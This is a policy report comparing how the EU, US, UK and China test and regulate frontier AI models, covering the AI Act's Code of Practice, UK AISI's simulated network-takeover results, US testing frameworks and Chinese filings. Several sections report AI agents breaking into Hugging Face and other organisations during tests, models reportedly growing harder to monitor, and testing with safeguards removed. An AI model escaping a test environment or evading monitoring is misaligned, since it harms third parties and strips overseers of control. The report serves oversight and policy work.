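### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act sets out duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to standards. Legislators decide what a company must achieve, and technical experts work out how it can show it has done so.

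Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to maintain technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Providers must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their products, a duty that the European Commission (2025) covers in guidance on transparency. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and misuse.

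The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, with numbers that can have decimal places. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

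Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

CSIS notes that US bills often set a higher threshold than the EU's. The EU's legislators expected to adjust theirs, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to this. The legal text still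 had the old figure in late July.

A threshold that is too low wastes the time of officials and smaller companies. Missing a capable model that took little computing power to develop would be more dangerous.

Harmonised standards don't take legal effect as soon as they are published. The Commission first checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, arranges for a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply only after that reference appears, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which calls this the "presumption of conformity". An authority can still object, for instance because the company did not actually follow the standard. CEN-CENELEC already describes EN 18286 as harmonised, although the standard's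 catalogue entry still listed it as "Not Harmonized" after the June vote.

Even with that reference, EN 18286 would not settle what a frontier developer must do, because it supports the rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. For general-purpose models, the EU is using a code of practice for now.

### The Code of Practice

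Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in several rounds, with comments from providers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. The chairs, who included Yoshua Bengio, acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, but still considered the result the best framework of its kind.

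The Code gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance. But the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its duties. Companies may also show compliance by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

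The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A developer writes a safety framework, then identifies and analyses the systemic risks of each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before proceeding.

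The other commitments cover safeguards, security, reporting, staff responsibilities, serious incidents and record-keeping. Some are very specific. For example, when a developer decides how to protect its models, it must plan for outside attackers who do not work for a state. The chapter defines such an attacker as a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

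It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI's security team knew of the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as serious, a similar rule in Australia would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company sent its email.

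Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, and the developer still sets its own tiers. The main difference is that it must justify them to the AI Office, which sees the safety framework without redactions. The Code also generally requires tests by independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip these tests if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

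*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Zhipu AI, Samsung and Naver, which all made the Seoul commitments, are not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek.

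*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that does not sign still has the same legal duties if it offers its model in the EU, and that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The company would have to prove compliance in its own way, which is probably slower and less certain than signing, but Meta still refused to sign.

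### What a developer must document for one duty

One duty in the Code is to evaluate a model with methods that are at least state of the art. This includes good elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers might give it better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time. If they don't, they may wrongly conclude that a poorly equipped model is harmless.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can write and run code. The developer has to consider cyber offence, so it describes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The Code requires the testers to get as much out of the model as such a gang could, and also to test it the way ordinary customers will use it. If the gang would give the model hacking tools and fifty attempts, the testers should do the same.

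Test results depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, but if the attempts are independent, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in fifty. A developer that reported only the 5% would make the model look much safer than it is.

For this part of its assessment, the developer would have to document the following:

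| Subject | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Risk model | How the gang could use the model to get into the network, and how likely and severe the harm would be |
| Test method | The tasks, how the testers ran them and how they scored the results |
| Elicitation | The tools, instructions, extra training and computing time the model received |
| Results | All relevant scores, with comparisons across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable |
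| Samples | At least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Testers | The access and other resources that internal and outside testers received |
| Safeguards | How the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model |
| Decision | Why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would change that judgement |

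The developer puts all of this into a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version first. The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

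An official can tell from such a report whether the testers examined the model rigorously enough. But the Code does not specify the tasks, the number of attempts or the score at which a model counts as too dangerous. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. This keeps the Code from going out of date quickly, but two honest developers may still produce results that are not comparable.

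The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation duty with what eight developers had reported about their models. One entry mentions flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in weapons-related tests. In the hospital example, the chance of at least one success would be 23% with five attempts and 92% with fifty. A testing standard could set the number of attempts, which the Code leaves to each developer.

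The Code has already made some work reusable across borders. METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, wrote an example safety framework and marked which passages come from the Code and which from California's law. A developer that follows both can start from one document.

### The American and Chinese routes

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its main standards documents are voluntary. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it "govern" by assigning responsibility for risks, "map" where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" the risks, and "manage" them, starting with the most important. The framework is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test. A bank and a frontier developer can both use it, but it doesn't specify what score makes a model too dangerous to release.

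In February 2026, the US testing centre CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the World Internet Conference lists among recent American measures. The initiative is meant to make agents secure and able to work with different companies' systems. For example, a standard way for agents to identify themselves would help a website's owner find out which company is responsible for an agent. That could have been useful in the Medicare case, where the agency learned of the breach from OpenAI. But an agent that breaks into a server might not identify itself honestly, so such a standard would also need security controls that the agent cannot bypass.

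State laws can give voluntary standards more weight. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If NIST or ISO produced a good test for cyber capabilities, these developers would have to address it, though not necessarily use it, even if Congress passed no new law.

In China, standards are more closely connected to government supervision. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, brings together officials, companies and researchers. It published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework describes risks from the technology itself and from its use, including loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, and matches them with technical and organisational measures. Like NIST's framework, it is guidance rather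 than law.

The binding rules are separate and narrower. The World Internet Conference describes China's approach as targeted, with rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction and agents. TC260 supplies technical detail for some of these rules. Its requirements for providers of generative AI services, published in February 2024, include keeping at least 2,000 test questions and achieving a 90% pass rate for sampled answers.

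That is more exact than anything in the EU's Code or NIST's framework. But the questions mainly check whether a service produces content that the authorities prohibit or consider harmful, so a model could pass even if no one has measured how much it would help a skilled hacker. A pass mark is easier to set for content because officials can decide in advance which answers are unacceptable. For dangerous capabilities, researchers still have to establish which test results would predict real harm.

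## The case for testing models by agreement

Finding out which test results predict real harm requires testing real models, and the most capable ones belong to private companies. A government without its own testers has to rely on the developer's account of what a new model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics said the company was exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. A company may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation, and a minister can't tell which from a press release. British ministers, however, could ask UK AISI, which had tested the model itself.

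Supporters of testing by agreement want governments to collect such evidence now instead of waiting for a law. This requires only a willing developer and a state body with competent staff. UK AISI has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, the year it was founded. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, when the British testers already had almost three years of practice.

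Cooperation can also produce better tests. Officials with a legal right to examine a model may not know how to get the best performance out of it, while the developer's engineers usually do. The government's intelligence agencies know which attacks hostile states attempt, and its weapons laboratories know which steps in building a weapon are hardest. They can't share much of this with a company, but they can use it to design a test.

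Early tests of frontier models also give a government some warning about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run outside any company's control. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in an unreleased American model will be available to criminals around the world about half a year after that model's release. Hospitals and banks could use that time to repair their systems.

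But all of this depends on the developers' consent. Testers who want access to the next model have a reason not to embarrass its developer. A foreign government can also interrupt access. UK AISI lost its early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked American developers to withhold new models. Companies do have good reasons to keep cooperating, since they get expert testing from the state and an argument that legislation is unnecessary. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

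### The stages of a voluntary test

The process starts with an access agreement, which can settle who may use the model, how testers will protect it from theft, and what they may publish. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests after release and in classified settings, and let experts from other agencies take part. The agreements built on older partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's policies. An agreement is quicker to make than a law but also easier to change when a government or a company changes its mind.

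Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model. A few weeks may be enough for automated tests, which can run many attempts at once, but not for a study in which beginners spend months learning laboratory skills with a model's help. The testers also need to know which version they have. Developers often continue to train a model while outsiders test it, so the testers may receive a "checkpoint", a copy saved partway through training, and customers may later get a more capable version.

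Because of its safeguards, a public model will usually refuse to help with an attack, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have helped. Edwards reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of these versions show what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting around the safeguards. Testers have to repeat the tests with the safeguards on to learn what an ordinary customer could do.

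The testers then choose or design their tests, ideally starting from a particular danger. If they worry about novices making chemical weapons, they can ask the model questions and have chemists mark the answers. This is cheap, but a correct answer doesn't prove that a novice could carry out the work. Simulated tasks and tests with human volunteers are closer to real conditions but cost more. In each case the testers need a comparison, such as an expert's performance or what a volunteer achieves with only a search engine. They also have to keep the tasks secret.

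After testing, the testers report to the developer. Voluntary testing can reduce risk most directly at this stage, because the developer still has time to act before release. If the testers have found a way to make the model ignore its safeguards, engineers can fix the weakness and ask them to try again. If the model is more capable than expected, the company can restrict who gets it. The company can also release the model unchanged, since the agreement gives the testers no veto.

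Publication is the last step in testing, and it may not happen. Testers have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a successful attack would help attackers and could reveal trade secrets. But other governments, customers and researchers cannot learn from results they never see. UK AISI has published detailed findings about several named models, while its American counterpart stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

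### UK AISI

UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is not a regulator. The government announced it at Bletchley and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Ministers can change its priorities without a new law, so it is flexible but has little formal independence.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among its main successes, because private companies pay more. They also praise Inspect, the institute's publicly funded software for running evaluations. It is free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, which can save them the cost of building their own.

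In October 2025, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocated £240 million to the institute for a spending period that ends in 2029/2030, or about £60 million a year if it covers four financial years. A year later, the government added £120 million for testing and research on AI systems and for developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The new money would raise the budget by half if spent over the same years.

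Two days before the announcement on 24 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The package also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The British government therefore wants help from the companies whose models it tests, which may make it more reluctant to confront them.

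UK AISI publishes evaluations of single models and a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on the whole field. Its research also goes beyond cyber attacks, and includes a large set of experiments, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. Companies have commercial reasons to study how well a model sells a product, but fewer to publish how well it changes political opinions.

The institute also advises ministers directly. On 30 November 2026, it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by its two directors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also believed,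 though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. No test of a present model can confirm this judgement about the future, but the directors had seen test results from several competing developers, which hardly anyone inside a single company has.

Burnham then offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it on new standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, sees the institute as Britain's way of keeping in touch with American and Chinese developments, but describes it as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

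### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, which the institute calls "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to gain full control of it in 32 steps. It must explore the network, find weaknesses and use what it learns on one machine to reach the next. Many older tests check one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of such skills over hours or days without losing track of the plan.

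The testers measure how often a model completes the whole attack and how many steps it completes on average. The average can show progress long before the first success. Until April 2026 every model had failed to take over the network, so counting only complete attacks would have given a model that managed only a few steps the same score of zero as one that nearly succeeded.

The institute estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours, which indicates how much skilled work the model might replace. The model may need a different amount of time, and some experts might not succeed at all. In each attempt, the model may read and write up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments.

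In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

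| Model | Results reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | April | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| GPT-5.5, updated result | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because each version made only ten attempts. Randomly splitting nine successes and eleven failures into two groups of ten would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. A second simulation makes luck a less likely explanation. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, whereas the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same public name,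 so a reader who knew only the April results would have underestimated the newer one.

These results partly settle the dispute over whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors, and a competitor's model came close to it almost immediately. But the simulated company had no defenders, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that it also had no security monitoring and that the models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It remained unknown whether the model could take over a well-guarded bank.

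The institute uses a larger set of shorter tasks to measure how fast models are improving. Its staff timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then work out the longest task, measured in expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and an hour and a half at the faster one.

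Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. UK AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A government that relied on last year's estimate would overestimate how long it has to prepare. The institute advises organisations to start with basics such as regular software updates and strict control over who can use which systems.

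### The American centre and its three names

The American testing body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The new names moved the emphasis from safety to innovation, but the centre kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

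CAISI did this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, although the US centre is much closer to the leading developers. ABC News also describes a leadership crisis. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

Two former officials said that the government had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could suppress or soften findings that companies dislike. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. It also has not said how it will monitor the White House Accord, the voluntary safety pact that leading companies signed in September,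 so it is unclear whether CAISSI will have a role in that monitoring.

Partnerships let the centre do more than its budget would otherwise allow. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre under a February 2025 research agreement. The government chose the subject. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem consists of realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. For example, a method for making a useful material may also work for a dangerous one.

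Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They were worse at judging risk, often disagreeing with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised that the information could be misused. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

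DualChem can help officials compare models and find weak safeguards, but it does not measure how much more a novice could do with a model's help. Measuring that would require people to attempt a task with and without the model. Scale also has a commercial interest in the partnership, since it builds tests for governments and companies and has offered to repeat the exercise in other fields. That doesn't make the results wrong, but CAISSI needs enough experts of its own to check its partners' work.

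### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links it to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The order is the most detailed American plan so far for testing frontier models before release, but it covers cyber capabilities and not biological or chemical risks.

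*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave several departments and agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but doesn't need their approval.

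The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model that it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government has to protect the model and the company's secrets.
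3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft provided for 90 days. The framework also depends on the developer making a request, so a company that never asks can release a very capable model without the government having tested it. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

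The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. This could make early access much more valuable. If a new model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, it can be fixed before criminals have a similar model.

Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage, for example when a bank can search its systems with a new model a month before its competitors. The order contains no public criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such choices against companies it is in conflict with. His concern has some basis, because the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic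 was suing to overturn the decision.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin to use the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government also did not say who had seen the document.

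There are sensible reasons for keeping the tests secret, but they don't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. Developers could train their models for a published test, and attackers could learn which methods American agencies take most seriously. The NSA also knows more about breaking into networks than almost any civilian body. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls on computer chips already work similarly.

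The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the power of the NSA director, who is responsible both for the standard and for deciding whether a model meets it. No outside expert checks either step. If the classified test missed an important kind of attack, the director might pass over a dangerous model, and nobody outside the government would be able to notice.

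The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money, which matters when the government has only 30 days. The research centres are also less independent of the government than of industry, since several rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical mistake but might be slower to challenge a political decision.

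The NSA does not appear to have answered this objection in public. The nearest thing to an official position came six weeks earlier, when its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

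## The case for giving regulators power to demand tests and audits

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary test when it expects a bad result. Suppose a company's engineers suspect that their new model could plan an attack on a power grid. Government testers would probably confirm this, and the company might lose months of sales to a competitor. It could tell the testers that the model isn't ready, give them a weaker version or release the model without their test. Officials would then know less about this model than about models that worried their developers less.

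For this reason, supporters of regulation want the law to require access, disclosure and correction. Access means that officials or independent experts can examine a model even if its developer objects. Disclosure means that the developer hands over its own test results and reports incidents. Correction means that the developer repairs, restricts or withdraws a model when the regulator demands it. If a regulator has only some of these powers, testers may find a danger that nobody has to fix, or officials who can order a fix may not know about the problem, as happened in Australia for weeks after the Medicare breach.

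Duties that apply to every developer also protect careful companies. If one developer waits four weeks for a test while its competitor launches, the competitor gains customers by being less careful. A law that makes both wait removes this advantage, at least where it applies.

Clear public examples of a developer leaving a test over a bad result are hard to find, although outsiders might never hear of one. The best-known interruption, in which UK AISI lost early access for 17 days, began with a request from the White House. A British access law might not have prevented it, because American companies would have had to choose which government to disobey. Legal powers work best when companies don't want to lose access to a government's market, which puts the EU, with about 450 million people, in a better position than most.

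### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It exercises many of them through its AI Office, and they range from a letter to a ban:

1. Request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the AI Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state a purpose and a deadline, and the provider has to answer.
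2. Evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the member states' AI Board first.
3. Demand corrective measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead.
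4. Impose a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, as well as for breaching its main duties. Without these penalties, a developer with something to hide might lose less by refusing access than by granting it.

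The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that run it. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal the test questions.

Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. But in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It therefore couldn't use interim measures against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. It could still act under Article 93, but that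 would probably take longer.

The AI Office also has ways to learn what companies don't tell it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report problems anonymously. Businesses that build products on another company's model can file complaints about the model's provider. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so ordinary citizens can't use it to report a suspected breach of those duties.

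### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's first case came from two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. A testing partner had accidentally left a simulated environment connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies were already talking informally with the Commission on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

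The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including how companies use outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among those the Commission contacted.

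Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title makes answering sound optional, as it is for some AI systems under the Act, but Article 91 contains no such exception for providers of general-purpose models.

In September the Commission turned to public warnings. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents.

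The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that month. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

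In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. By then, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, corrective measures or fines. That is not surprising after four months, but nobody yet knows how well the stronger powers work. The Future Society and other groups have urged European leaders to use all of these powers if necessary, up to removing models from the market.

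### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic had no duties under it for models they were still testing.

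A Commission official offered a compromise in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Rules that apply only after an escape come too late to require the strong safeguards developers need beforehand, though the Commission could still deter other companies by punishing the first ones whose models escape.

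The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. Virkkunen also maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That reading would let the regulator examine a company's work before a release, the stage governments know least about. The courts may have to decide whether that reading is compatible with the exemption for testing.

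### China tests services before the public can use them

China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for such services took effect. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most chatbots open to the public. The provider then goes through these steps:

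1. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside assessor.
2. It sends the results to its province's cyberspace authority, with details of the model, training data and safeguards. Officials there review the documents and typically try out the service themselves.
3. The provincial authority passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If the regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

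China calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a provider can't safely open its service to the public without it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A company that builds a product on a model that has already been filed can usually complete a simpler registration instead. Authorities can also inspect a service after launch, ask how the provider trained it, and suspend it if the provider doesn't correct serious problems.

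The standards committee TC260 supplied the test method in February 2024. A national standard with largely the same figures followed in November 2025. These are the main checks:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
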